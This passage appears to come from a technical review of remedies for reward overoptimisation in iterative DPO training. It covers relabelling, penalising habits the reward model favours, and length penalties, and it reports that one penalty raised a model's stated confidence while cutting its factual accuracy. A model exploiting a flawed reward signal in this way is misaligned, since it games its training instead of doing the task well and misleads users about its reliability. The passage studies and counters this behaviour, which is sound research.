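The best-supported remedy is to collect new labels on the policy's current responses. In the example with D, about 100 of 200 new pairs sampled after the third round would compare D with A or B. D would lose about 82 of those comparisons under accurate labels, whereas the old labeller predicts that it would win 82. Wolf and colleagues' results suggest adding the new labels to the old ones and restarting from the supervised model, because continuing from an overoptimised policy often fails. They tested this with PPO and a simulated labeller, so it is unknown how much it would help on-policy DPO with human labels.

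Changing the labeller during the run can also work. Every five steps, Baldo and colleagues had a language model read 32 responses and describe any undesirable habit that the reward model seemed to favour. A second model then checked every response for the listed habits, and each one it found lowered the response's reward by half a point. With these penalties, the final benchmark scores were 3.80 and 60.5, both a little below their peaks, compared with 3.37 and 54.8 without penalties. The language model that wrote the penalties also graded the main counselling benchmark, but the gain was similar when Kimi-K3 graded it instead. The method can only penalise a habit after it has appeared, and it requires an extra check on every response.

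Length control reliably changes length, but it may cause other damage. Lamparth and colleagues subtracted a penalty for each token while training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with four seeds per setting. The strongest penalty cut the average reply from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Neither changed in runs without the penalty. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same with the penalty, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the harm. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that an earlier method with a length penalty, iterative length-regularised DPO, avoided excessive verbosity without losing quality.

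Adding a supervised term on the preferred responses is a gentler way to control length. In the speech-style experiment, a weight of 0.1 brought replies back to the intended length and kept the conversational style. A weight of 0.3 also corrected the length but removed the style.

The evidence for a stronger reference pull is less direct. With a fixed reference, raising β from 1 to 2 would hold D at about 0.02 instead of 0.05, but would also halve the pull towards A and B. Wolf and colleagues kept their KL penalty constant, so their results do not show how much a larger one would help. *TPMM-DPO* used a weighted merge of earlier models as the reference instead of the latest policy. Its win rate reached 38.8% in the third round, when ordinary iterative DPO had dropped to 23.4%. A simple average of the earlier models reached 31.6%. This supports keeping older models in the reference, but does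 not isolate the effect of the pull's strength.
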